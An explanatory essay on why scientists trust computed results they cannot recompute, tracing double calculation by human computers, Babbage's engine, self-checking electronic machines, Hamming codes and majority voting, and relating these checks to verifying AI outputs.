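# How scientists came to trust machine computation, and what that implies for verifying AI outputs

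## Reasons for trusting a result nobody has recomputed

Scientific computation means getting results by calculation when theory supplies the equations but no ready answer. For a long time, astronomers and navigators paid people called "computers" to calculate tables of numbers. Electronic machines took over in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) places the first computer simulations just after the Second World War, in meteorology and nuclear physics. They have since spread to most sciences, including economics and medicine.

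Readers of computed results almost never redo the calculation, and usually they could not. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) argues in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce them in practice. Konrad Hinsen adds in *Computation in Science* that some scientific methods now exist only as efficient code that its users, and sometimes even its authors, can no longer follow. AI systems have made results even harder for people to check, because they produce proofs, programs and papers faster than people can read them. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

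The motto of the Royal Society, *nullius in verba*, means "take nobody's word for it". Roger Highfield, science director of the Science Museum Group, wants to add "take no machine's word for it either". Nobody can follow that advice literally, so in practice it means having good reasons to trust a result. Trust is warranted when someone relies on a result for reasons that make it likely to be right. People also rely on results out of habit or because an authority issued them, and such trust can be misplaced for years before anyone notices.

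### Three grounds for trust

A scientist who has not recomputed a number may still trust it because they know how the process behind it works, because that process has a good track record, or because they have some other check on that particular number. Most scientists rely on a mixture of these reasons, but distinguishing them is useful because they fail in different ways.

One reason to trust a result is knowing how it was produced. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, imagine a programmer who understands the circuits of a processor and writes, in machine code, a program that prints "hello world". That programmer can give a reason for every step, but nobody can do the same for a climate model. Even complete knowledge of a design doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the actual machine may depart from the design, for example when a gear slips, a bit of memory flips, or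 somebody loads last year's data.

Trusting a program on its track record requires no such insight. If it has predicted a thousand eclipses to the second, it will probably get the next one right. But a track record can mislead, depending on what counted as success. Juan Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. By Durán's account, it classified about 95% of them correctly. To test whether the network had merely memorised the pictures, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. Durán still denies that facial traits alone could justify calling anyone a criminal, however accurate the sorting. The score measures agreement with the labels on one collection of photographs, and an unnoticed difference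 in how the two groups of pictures were obtained could have produced the same result.

People can check a result without understanding how it was produced or knowing the method's track record. For example, anyone can test a claimed solution to an equation by substituting it and seeing whether the two sides agree, however the solution was found. This makes checking the most attractive reason for trusting AI output, since the process is obscure and the track record short. But many results have no easy check (a forecast of sea level in 2100 has none before then), and a check settles only the question that the checker thought to ask.

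### Recomputation, certificates and specifications

The most obvious check is independent recomputation, which means getting the same result again with different people, machines, programs or methods, as when two clerks add the same column of figures in separate rooms. But if both clerks misread a 7 as a 1 because they work from the same unclear sheet, they will agree on a wrong total. A mistake that supposedly independent checkers tend to make together is called a correlated error, and it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

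Suppose, for illustration, that each clerk gets one sum in a hundred wrong. If their mistakes are fully independent, both will get the same sum wrong once in ten thousand, and they will seldom get the same wrong total. Now suppose that a tenth of each clerk's errors come from the shared sheet. Both will then get the same sum wrong about once in a thousand, nearly always with the same wrong total. Adding more clerks with the same sheet will not bring that rate below one in a thousand.

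Simulations can also agree because they share a mistake. Durán and Formanek describe how Ajelli and colleagues compared two models of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people through a detailed reconstruction of Italian society, and the other followed whole populations and the travel between them. Agreement between models with such different structures is real evidence that a result does not come from one model's simplifications. Rerunning a single model with new parameters would show far less. But the team gave both models the same starting conditions, as a fair comparison required, so a mistake in those conditions would have affected both.

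Sometimes the producer of a result can supply a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm the result without repeating the work that found it. For example, someone who claims that 8,051 is not a prime number can attach the factors 83 and 97, and one multiplication confirms the claim. Programs that search for mathematical proofs can also attach certificates, though these are much longer.

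Any check also needs a specification, the exact statement of what a program should do or what a theorem says. A specification can be wrong because of a simple omission. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the names come out in alphabetical order, a program that returns an empty list meets it, because there is no requirement that the output include every name.

Engineers separate verification from validation. Verification means checking that a calculation, program or proof does what its specification says. Validation means checking that the specification or model fits the real question or the real world. An engineer verifies a flood simulation by confirming that it solves its equations correctly, and validates it by comparing its floods with real ones. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the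 philosopher Eric Winsberg that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because their faults cancel the errors of the numerical method. Neither the equations nor the method is then right by itself, and only the combination is tested against data. The distinction is still useful, because a program can solve its equations correctly even when they don't describe a real river.

### Freivalds's test: a check cheaper than the calculation

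In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers, with far less computation than multiplying them takes. Scientific programs multiply matrices constantly. If A and B each have n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product AB, or about n³ steps in total. Freivalds's test checks a claim that a third matrix, C, equals AB.

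*CSE525*, a set of university lecture notes (Alexandrova and Lei, 2013), gives the procedure for checking whether AB equals C. The checker tosses a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result to get A(Br). The checker also computes Cr separately. If the two columns differ, C is wrong. Computing AB first would require the full matrix multiplication that the test is meant to avoid. Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only n² steps, and the test does this three times, so matrices with a thousand rows require three million multiplications instead of a billion.

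A correct C always passes, but a wrong one may pass by luck. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 in place of 50. If the coins give r = (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), which reveals the error. The column (1, 1) also reveals it, because the second entries are 93 and 94. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 0) multiply the wrong entry by zero, so they miss it. Two of the four possible columns reveal the error, so the check misses it with probability 1/2.

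A wrong matrix C passes the test with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. For C to pass, every entry of Dr must be zero, including the one in row i, which equals d times r_j plus a contribution from the other entries of r. If the coins for those other entries are tossed first, their contribution is a fixed number s, and C can pass only if r_j equals −s/d. Since r_j is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and at most one of those values can equal −s/d, the probability that r_j equals −s/d is at most 1/2.

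Repeating the test with new coin flips halves the bound each time. After twenty rounds, the probability that a wrong product has passed every one is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For the thousand-row matrices, twenty rounds take about a seventeenth of the computation needed to recompute the product.

The randomness in this guarantee comes entirely from the checker's coin flips. The bound is therefore the same whether C comes from a careful colleague, a failing chip or an AI system that nobody understands, provided that nobody can choose C after seeing the flips. The rounds are also independent by construction, which nobody could guarantee for the clerks.

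The test cannot detect whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply, which is a matter for validation. Rounding can also make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the arithmetic allows, so the checker has to decide how large a difference to accept. Mascagni, Ji and Li later adapted the test for large machines in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, replacing the zeros and ones in r with random numbers from a bell curve. They recommend such checks especially for very large matrices and for computers prone to soft errors, which are temporary faults that corrupt data without damaging the hardware.

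### The dispute over opaque computation

Few results come with a check as good as this one, and philosophers disagree about what justifies trusting the rest. Humphreys introduced the central term, *epistemic opacity*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys holds that most of computational science is essentially opaque to humans. Julian Newman objected that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that well-built programs remain open to inspection. Durán and Formanek reasonably reply that good engineering hides details on purpose, because programmers divide software into modules so that they need not look inside each one.

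In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, in which a computer worked through 1,834 cases that no one could check by hand. Two years later, Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem now rested on an empirical premise, roughly that carefully written programs give true outputs. If so, the theorem was no longer known a priori, that is, by reason alone. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey describe Tyler Burge's 1998 answer, which compares using a computer to relying on memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning and carries on. She does not first test her memory, and the lemma does not become an empirical claim because she remembered it. She is entitled to rely on memory unless she has some reason to doubt it. Burge grants the same entitlement to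 people who use a computer to carry out reasoning they understand themselves.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue against extending this entitlement to trust unchecked results to simulations, which involve approximations, tuning and engineering compromises that need evidence of their own. They point out that nobody trusts a particular mathematician's sums merely because mathematics is trustworthy. Even for proofs, the entitlement lasts only until someone has a reason to doubt the result, and anyone who has seen a computer give a wrong answer already has one.

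Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in trusting a simulation without seeing how it works inside. They build on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine: a good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine does not. *Computational reliabilism* applies this idea to simulations and also requires researchers to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. Those reasons can come from verification and validation, from comparing diverse models, from a history of successes and failures, or from expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself. Each source must itself be reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

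Symons and Jack Horner make the more damaging criticism, that errors in programs do not scatter like errors of measurement. A program may handle thousands of inputs correctly and fail on the next because that input follows an untested branch, and a typical scientific program has more than a hundred million possible paths. A success rate from a sample of runs is therefore weak evidence about the untested paths. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that nobody can judge an artefact's reliability without knowing its internal features.

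*Beyond transparency* extends computational reliabilism to machine learning, and *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) examines whether it can cover generative AI. The latter paper assumes that generative models will inevitably hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods), but argues that researchers can still use them if they know enough about when the errors occur, and enough about the thing under study from other sources, to filter the output. A reliabilism that ignores the nature and source of the errors would be inadequate for rigorous science. Being able to filter errors requires much less than full transparency, but it seems to be the least a working scientist could accept, since even a model that is right 99 times in 100 is a poor foundation for anyone who cannot tell which answer is wrong.

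Duede and Davey reach a similar conclusion about AI in mathematics. They compare an opaque model to a genius whose explanations no one can follow. A long run of correct theorems gives inductive grounds for believing the next one, but not mathematical knowledge. Their solution is to check the work itself. In 2023 researchers used a language model to evolve programs that build sets of eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings add up to zero, digit by digit, modulo 3. One program produced a set of 512 strings; the previous record was 496. How the model arrived at that program is obscure, but the set is easy to test. For each of its 130,816 pairs, exactly one string would complete a forbidden triple, and a short program can check whether the set contains it. For proofs too long for anyone to read, Duede and Davey would use a proof checker whose every step people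 understand. They argue that its approval gives a priori knowledge even when the source of the proof is a black box. They leave open whether anyone can build comparable checkers for other sciences.

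## Human computers and double calculation, 1765 to 1945

Eighteenth-century sailors depended on tables of numbers that they had no time to recalculate. Nevil Maskelyne, who became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1765, published such tables every year from 1767 in the *Nautical Almanac*. A navigator could measure the angle between the Moon and a star, look up the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur, and work out the ship's longitude from the difference between that time and local time. Predicting the angle from scratch took more than four hours. With the Almanac, the whole job took about thirty minutes, but the navigator had to trust the people who had calculated the tables.

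These human computers had many chances to make mistakes. According to Mary Croarken, in the Computer Conservation Society's *Computer Resurrection* (2007), one entry could require looking up 12 numbers in other tables and doing 14 operations on them. In the worst case, one wrong digit could put a ship 60 miles from where its navigator thought it was.

### Maskelyne's computers and comparers

Maskelyne employed 35 computers between 1767 and 1811, with four to nine working at any one time. Most were schoolmasters, clergymen or surveyors who calculated at home for extra money. Each new computer received a set of books and a list of "computing rules" for every calculation. Maskelyne gave each month of the Almanac to two computers, who sent their tables to Greenwich. He passed both sets to a third person, the comparer, who looked for disagreements and wrote back to the computers with corrections.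 The comparer also recalculated a few values, in case both computers had made the same systematic error.

For the Moon's position, one computer calculated where the Moon would be at noon each day, and the other, the "anti-computer", calculated where it would be at midnight. The comparer merged the two lists and tested whether the combined numbers ran smoothly. After this check, the computers filled in the positions for every three hours and calculated the angles that sailors needed. Because the two lists contained different numbers, copying was useless at the first stage, and a slip by either person would disturb the run of numbers. But both computers followed Maskelyne's rules, so a mistake in a rule could have produced wrong positions that still passed the comparer's test.

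In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchens noticed that tables from two computers, Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins, agreed too closely to have been calculated separately. People who work separately make different slips, but Keach and Robbins had been copying each other's work. Both lived in London and went to the same coffee house. Maskelyne dismissed them and demanded payment for the extra trouble they had caused Hitchens. From then on he tried to give each month's tables to two computers who lived far apart.

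Maskelyne also compared the Almanac each year with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*, and published corrections. This check may not have been fully independent. Royal Museums Greenwich (2012) quotes a satirical attack by "a Sea Officer", who accused the British of copying parts of their tables from the French. The museum's writer thinks the copying went the other way, but either way the two publications would have shared any errors in the copied parts.

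Double calculation evidently also depended on good management. Croarken reports that the Almanac had an enviable reputation for accuracy in Maskelyne's lifetime, and credits the care he took in training computers and getting them to check their own work. The work seems to have suffered after his death, according to Baker, Dunn and colleagues in *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (2025). An Act of 1818 put Thomas Young in charge.

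### When separate computers agreed on a wrong number

The French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised a much bigger calculation between 1793 and 1796. The new metric system divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, so France needed new trigonometric tables, and Prony planned to make them the most accurate ever produced. He said he would make his calculations the way people make pins, an idea he took from Adam Smith's account of the division of labour. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group used them to calculate starting values, and a third group only added and subtracted. Prony later wrote of 150 to 200 computers, but Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, went through the salary lists and thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25.

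Adding and subtracting were enough because of the *method of differences*. Take the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64. Subtracting each from the next gives the first differences 7, 19 and 37. Subtracting again gives the second differences 12 and 18, and once more gives a third difference of 6. For cubes the third difference is always 6, so a computer can find the next cube with three additions: 18 + 6 = 24, 37 + 24 = 61, and 64 + 61 = 125. The same procedure works for logarithms and sines over short stretches, if someone supplies fresh starting values at regular intervals.

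Prony had all the work done twice, and two sets of manuscripts survive. Roegel found them nearly identical, including their errors. He concludes that whenever the two calculations disagreed, somebody redid one until they matched. The agreement between the finished manuscripts is therefore poor evidence that two people reached the same number independently.

The logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 10,000, which the computers worked out to 19 decimal places, seem to have escaped this treatment. Roegel checked the last 105 of them against exact values. Each manuscript had 102 wrong, yet the two manuscripts differed on only 21 of these values, so the computers must have agreed on a wrong value at least 81 times. Most of these errors amount to a few units in the last place and would not matter to anyone who needed 12 decimals. Roegel suggests that the computers may have wrongly dropped a term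 from a formula. This would be a correlated error, which careful arithmetic could not have prevented.

A larger mistake misled Prony. Both manuscripts give the logarithm of 1082 with an 8 instead of a 7 in the tenth decimal place. Prony noticed that Henry Briggs's table of 1624 had a different value and counted it as an error by Briggs.

The best-known account of such errors comes from Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science. In *The calculating engine*, an essay for the *Edinburgh Review*, Lardner (1834) wrote that Prony had often seen three or more computers, working separately, return the same number, "and *that result wrong*". He gave no source, and the surviving manuscripts cannot confirm the claim because they record only what remained after correction.

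Lardner had a better-documented case from the astronomer Francis Baily. Two people had separately computed the position of the star χ Cephei for the Astronomical Society's catalogue, and their results agreed in every figure. A third person examined the catalogue and noticed nothing. Baily suspected a mistake, recalculated the position, and got the same wrong answer. He found the error only when he went through the calculation again.

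Lardner still considered separate computers the best check on calculation, and advised that they also use different methods. Edward Sang later followed this principle, as he explained in *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*. He calculated logarithms to 28 places and connected each prime with two different sets of other primes. To illustrate, 7 × 11 × 13 is one more than 1,000, so the logarithm of 13 follows from those of 2, 5, 7 and 11, plus a small correction. 4 × 13 is also one more than 3 × 17, which gives a second route through 2, 3 and 17. If the logarithm of 7 is wrong, the two routes will give different values for the logarithm of 13.

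Different methods help less if they draw on the same data. The mathematician Charles Babbage warned in an 1822 letter to Sir Humphry Davy that errors in printed tables were especially dangerous because independent computers who used the same table would get the same wrong result. Programmers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

Agreement between published tables could be even weaker evidence that they were correct. While preparing for a survey of Ireland, people comparing tables of logarithms found six errors common to several of them. Lardner reported that a wider search found the same six errors in thirteen sets published in London between 1633 and 1822, in six more from other European cities, and in one printed in Chinese characters. All six appeared in Adriaan Vlacq's tables of 1628, and later compilers had evidently copied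 them, so the twenty tables together provided no more evidence for those numbers than a single table would have.

### Babbage's plan to prevent errors

Babbage wanted to remove people from both the calculation and the printing. His Difference Engine would carry out the method of differences using wheels marked with the digits 0 to 9. An attendant would set the starting numbers, and every turn of the machine would produce the next entry by addition.

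Carrying received special attention, with good reason. Lardner examined nineteen errors that had been found in Michael Taylor's logarithm tables of 1792 by comparing them with a French manuscript, and he traced eighteen to carrying. The human computers had forgotten to carry, or had carried when they should not have. In the machine, a wheel passing from 9 to 0 released a catch, which was used in the next quarter-turn to move the neighbouring wheel forward by one.

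Other parts of the engine dealt with wear and bad workmanship. Springs pressed rollers or cones into shaped seats, which pushed a slightly misplaced wheel back to its exact position. A larger displacement would jam the whole machine. Lardner wrote that the engine would "either calculate rightly, or not at all". This design is sensible because a user notices when a machine has stopped but may never notice a wrong digit.

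Tables also had to be protected from printing errors. One of the six errors in Vlacq's tables probably arose when two loose pieces of type, a 4 and an 8, came out during printing and a pressman put them back in each other's places. Babbage first planned to have the machine set movable type, with a test for finding any wrong piece among the 30,000 in its boxes. By 1834 he had a simpler plan, in which the wheels would control steel punches that stamped each number into a copper plate. Printers would use the plate as a mould, so no one would copy a figure or handle loose type.

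Babbage also described a simple check for errors that got through anyway. Since the engine calculates each entry from the ones before, a mistake early on the page affects everything after it. An attendant could therefore compare the last number on the page with a value calculated separately and, if they agreed, accept the whole page. This works well for catching calculation errors, but a faulty punch might spoil one printed digit without affecting the wheels, and the last number would still be right. The separate value also has to be correct. Babbage never completed the full engine, so nobody in his lifetime learned how often these safeguards would have failed.

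### Checking a table by its differences

Human computers could use differences to check a finished table, however they had made it. Suppose a clerk copies out the cubes of the numbers 1 to 9 and writes 135 instead of 125. In the table below, each first difference is an entry minus the one above it, and each later column does the same with the column before it.

| Number | Entry | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Fourth difference |
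|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 12 | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 34 | 16 | −40 |
| 5 | **135** | 71 | 10 | −24 | 60 |
| 6 | 216 | 81 | 46 | 36 | −40 |
| 7 | 343 | 127 | 42 | −4 | 10 |
| 8 | 512 | 169 | 48 | 6 | |
| 9 | 729 | 217 | | | |

In a correct table of cubes, every third difference is 6 and every fourth difference is 0, so any other number in the last column comes from the mistake. If an entry is too large by e, the first differences contain errors of e and −e, because the previous entry is subtracted from the wrong one, which is then subtracted from the next. The errors in the second differences are e, −2e, e; in the third, e, −3e, 3e, −e; and in the fourth, e, −4e, 6e, −4e, e. The largest number in the last column, 60, is beside the wrong entry. Dividing it by 6 gives an error of 10, so the clerk can correct 135 to 125 without calculating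 any cubes.

The check is less sensitive for tables of rounded numbers. Each entry may be off by up to half a unit in its last place. The multipliers 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 add up to 16, so rounding alone can shift a fourth difference by up to 8 units. A one-unit mistake shifts it by at most 6 units and can easily go unnoticed.

Differencing shows only that the numbers follow some smooth rule, so it also misses any error that is itself smooth. If the clerk had misread the formula and tabulated n³ + n throughout, the fourth differences would all be zero and the table would pass the check. Differencing also cannot detect a mistake that a printer makes after the check.

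### Punched cards and the Mathematical Tables Project

By the 1920s, table makers could use office machines. In 1929, L. J. Comrie used Hollerith punched-card machines at the Nautical Almanac Office, which had replaced Maskelyne's network of home computers. By his figures, quoted in Columbia University's history of computing, the job required 20 million holes in half a million cards and cost less than £1,500, against an estimated £6,000 by hand. Comrie also wanted to eliminate steps in which people copied the results of one calculation into the next. When a card goes straight from one machine to another, nobody can misread a 7 as a 1. But a wrongly punched card supplies the same wrong number every time, so the punching needs to be checked.

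The Mathematical Tables Project, the largest computing organisation of the period, relied mostly on pencil and paper. The Works Progress Administration, an American agency that created jobs during the Depression, set it up in New York in 1938. By 1940 it had 450 staff, according to NIST, the US standards institute, and the project eventually produced 37 volumes. Its mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, had a doctorate from Cornell but had been working as a bookkeeper for a hat shop. She turned calculations into worksheets that people with little mathematical training could follow. One group did the arithmetic and another checked it for errors.

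Blanch soon found that calculating every number two or even three times was not enough. David Alan Grier explains in the MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* that people who do the same calculation by the same technique are likely to make the same mistakes. Her worksheets made the work possible by giving everyone the same technique, but this also made shared mistakes more likely. She therefore had her computers take differences of the finished tables, then differences of those differences, until the results should have been constant, so that a jump would show where to look for an error.

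The published tables seem to have been excellent. According to a US National Security Agency account, users found few errors in them, if any. The number they found depends partly on how hard they looked, but Blanch's method was well suited to catching the isolated slips that hundreds of people working by hand were bound to make.

### Corrections after publication

Users often found mistakes that the makers had missed. Baily alone discovered more than 500 in the solar and lunar tables behind the *Nautical Almanac*. Publishers printed lists of corrections, or errata, so that owners could fix their copies by hand. One set of tables for correcting observations of the Moon came with seven large pages of errata, with more than 1,100 corrections, some of which were wrong.

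Corrections to Taylor's tables introduced new errors. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed nineteen errors in the tables, but one entry in the list was itself wrong. The Almanac for 1833 corrected "cos. 4° 18′ 3″" to "cos. 14° 18′ 2″", which fixed the degrees but made the seconds wrong. The correct angle was 14° 18′ 3″, and Lardner remarked that the Almanac for 1836 would have to issue another correction.

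Lardner told such stories to win support for Babbage's engine. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* says that he used errors in tables as a dramatic device in his lectures, after his hosts judged the engine too difficult for their audiences. He counted over 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of tables and argued that many more must remain undiscovered. *Automatic Computation*, a history of Babbage's work, objects that he ignored how users gradually corrected tables over decades, and sometimes centuries. The criticism is fair, since readers can correct an error once it is acknowledged.

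Babbage published his table of logarithms in 1827, made without an engine and corrected through repeated checking. Proofreaders compared the proofs repeatedly with older tables, but they still found 32 errors in the last reading before the printer cast the metal plates, and eight more afterwards. Roegel notes that each new edition up to 1889 corrected mistakes in earlier ones while reusing the original plates, so printers did not have to reset the whole table and risk adding new errors.

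Errors in printed tables could keep spreading after someone had corrected them. The *Opus Palatinum*, a large collection of trigonometric tables published in 1596, had errors throughout its first 86 pages of cotangents and cosecants. Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated those pages and published replacements in 1607, but few copies were updated with them. J. C. Schulze worked from an uncorrected copy when he compiled a new collection in Berlin in 1778, and he reprinted the errors.

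## Electronic machines that check themselves, 1944 onwards

Electronic computers eliminated the mistakes of tired clerks, but their parts often failed. ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army during the Second World War, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes. It lost one every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum. The US Army's *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC*, written in 1948, puts the average run without a failure at only a few hours. That figure probably includes trouble with the machine's thousands of switches and plug-in contacts. Nine power cuts in November and December 1947 made things worse, since each could ruin four or five tubes.

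The maintenance team learned to fix a dead tube in about 15 minutes. Borderline tubes, which failed only once in a hundred to a thousand uses, were harder to deal with. In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950), Richard Hamming explained why an unnoticed failure does more harm in a computer than in a telephone exchange. An exchange handles many calls in parallel, so a bad part causes only a few wrong numbers, but a computer runs one long calculation through the same parts repeatedly, so a single undetected failure spoils everything after it.

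### Test problems with known answers

The Army tested ENIAC on problems whose answers the staff already knew. To test the multiplier, they fed in about 120 punched cards, each with two numbers and their correct product. ENIAC multiplied each pair 100 times, added up the results, divided the sum by 100 by shifting it two places to the right, and printed any difference from the product on the card. The repetition gave borderline tubes more chances to fail. The whole multiplier test took about a minute. But the shift dropped the sum's last two digits, so a small error in a single multiplication could go undetected.

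The full program took about half an hour. Four people then needed roughly another half-hour to set and reset 3,600 switches, and they could make mistakes while restoring the settings for the real problem. The staff partly guarded against this by checking the restored settings against a set recorded on cards. They also had a shorter test for major defects, which they could run every few hours and often leave set up throughout a job.

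Passing a test is only indirect evidence that a machine's calculations before and after the test were correct. UNIVAC I, which the US Census Bureau began using in 1951, had a fault that sometimes erased the memory when the machine read it. Eckert, Weiner and colleagues (1951) report in *The UNIVAC system* that the fault lasted a few minutes at most and could disappear for a week after an attempted repair. Another job ran smoothly for 15 minutes before a tape ran off its reel. A multiplication and a backward tape reading had together overloaded a timing signal, a fault that testing each operation separately would have missed.

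Operators could also run the real calculation twice and compare the answers. This catches most temporary faults, but a tube that has failed permanently may cause the same error in both runs. A test problem is better at finding permanent faults, so it made sense to use both methods.

### Codes and duplicate circuits

Bell Telephone Laboratories built computers from relays (electrically operated switches) that checked themselves continuously. Several used a *bi-quinary* code, with seven relays for each decimal digit. Two of the relays stood for 0 and 5, and the other five stood for the numbers 0 to 4, so the machine stored 8 by turning on the relays for 5 and 3. Exactly one relay in each group should be on. If a relay stuck open or shut, its group would have either none or two on, and the machine would stop.

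With this code, two failures in one group could still turn a valid digit into another valid digit, so Computer History Wiki's *Bell Telephone Laboratories relay computing devices* slightly overstates its reliability in crediting it with preventing erroneous results altogether. Hamming reported two or three relay failures a day among the 8,900 relays of two Bell computers at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, or about one in every two to three million relay operations. But the checks kept these failures from introducing undetected errors.

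The Aberdeen machines ran unattended at night and over weekends, so nobody was there to restart a job that stopped. A failure often ended the calculation, although the machine might then start on the next one.

The Eckert–Mauchly Computer Corporation, founded by ENIAC's designers, tried duplication instead. Its BINAC, completed in 1949 for the aircraft maker Northrop, had two processors. According to History of Information, both executed every instruction, and the machine compared the results. Duplication makes an undetected error much less likely, but it gives the machine twice as many parts that can fail and stop it. Irving Reed, in *The Dawn of the Computer Age*, recalls watching BINAC's acceptance demonstrations as a Northrop engineer and finding it "not very reliable".

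UNIVAC I came from the same company and duplicated only its most essential circuits, including the adder and the registers that held numbers during arithmetic. The memory had a check that needed less hardware than duplication. The machine stored each character as six binary digits, or bits, and added a seventh to make the number of ones odd. If one bit changed, the number of ones became even. Every five seconds the machine passed its whole memory through a circuit that counted the ones, which took about 1% of its computing time. The check missed errors in which two bits of the same character changed, because the number of ones stayed odd.

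Even with these checks, two tubes a week failed and stopped UNIVAC I during computation. Unscheduled repairs took an average of 17% of the time available for work. Eckert and colleagues still thought the duplicate circuits were worth their cost, partly because they helped engineers find faults. They said their faith in an unchecked machine of that size would be "exceedingly low". They had a commercial interest in the computer, but they also had eight months of experience with its failures.

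They were less convincing when they wrote that self-checking made further mathematical checks on their matrix calculations "completely unnecessary", apart from one overall check. Duplicate circuits cannot detect a mistake in the program, or a mistake in the design they share. Two Pentium chips with Intel's 1994 division fault, for example, would have made the same errors.

### Hamming's code on one flipped bit

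Hamming wanted machines to correct errors and carry on. In 1947 he left a relay computer running over a weekend and returned on Monday to find that it had stopped early in the job. According to MacTutor, he reasoned that if a machine can detect an error, it should also be able to locate it.

A parity check tests whether the number of ones in a group of bits is even. Hamming's seven-bit code uses three such checks on overlapping groups. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the check bits. To store the number 12, which is 1100 in binary, the machine puts 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the data positions. It then sets each check bit so that its group has an even number of ones. The full word is 0111100.

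Now suppose a fault flips the fifth bit, so the word becomes 0111000. The machine repeats the checks:

| Check | Positions | Bits found | Number of ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | passes |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | fails |

Checks 1 and 4 fail, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the machine flips the fifth bit back. This works for any position because Hamming put each bit in the checks whose numbers add up to its position. For example, 6 is 2 + 4, so the sixth bit is in checks 2 and 4. Three checks can pass or fail in eight ways, one for an error in each of the seven bits and one for no error.

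Two errors in one word are more dangerous. If a fault flips both the fifth and sixth bits, the word becomes 0111010. Checks 1 and 2 fail, so the machine wrongly changes position 3 and gets 0101010. Every check now passes, but this is the valid word for 2, and the original number was 12. Hamming added an eighth bit that makes the total number of ones even. The machine can then correct a single error, which makes the total odd, and stop when the total is even but other checks fail, which indicates a double error.

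Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. Three check bits can protect four data bits, but four can protect 11. However, a longer word is also more likely to contain two errors. A more basic limitation is that the code protects numbers only while a machine stores or moves them, not while it does arithmetic. If an adder produces a wrong sum and the machine encodes it correctly, the result passes every check.

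### Majority voting

John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in January 1952, published in 1956) showed how to build machines that tolerate wrong calculations. The simplest version gives the same input to three identical units and accepts the majority answer.

Suppose each of the three units is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), since there are three ways to choose the pair, and all three are wrong with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each unit is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so a single unit is wrong about 34 times as often as the majority.

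This calculation assumes independent failures and a perfect voter. Shared causes of failure weaken the check, as the shared sheet did for the two clerks. If power dips that upset all three units cause a tenth of each unit's failures, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. If the units fail independently but the voter also fails 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than with one unit and no voter.

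Von Neumann therefore looked for a way to build a whole machine, voters included, from unreliable parts. He first proved that voting throughout a machine could control errors if each part failed less than 0.73% of the time. But this method tripled the number of parts for every further step in a chain of operations, so a chain of 160 steps would multiply the number of parts by about 2 × 10⁷⁶. He noted that this factor was somewhat larger than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

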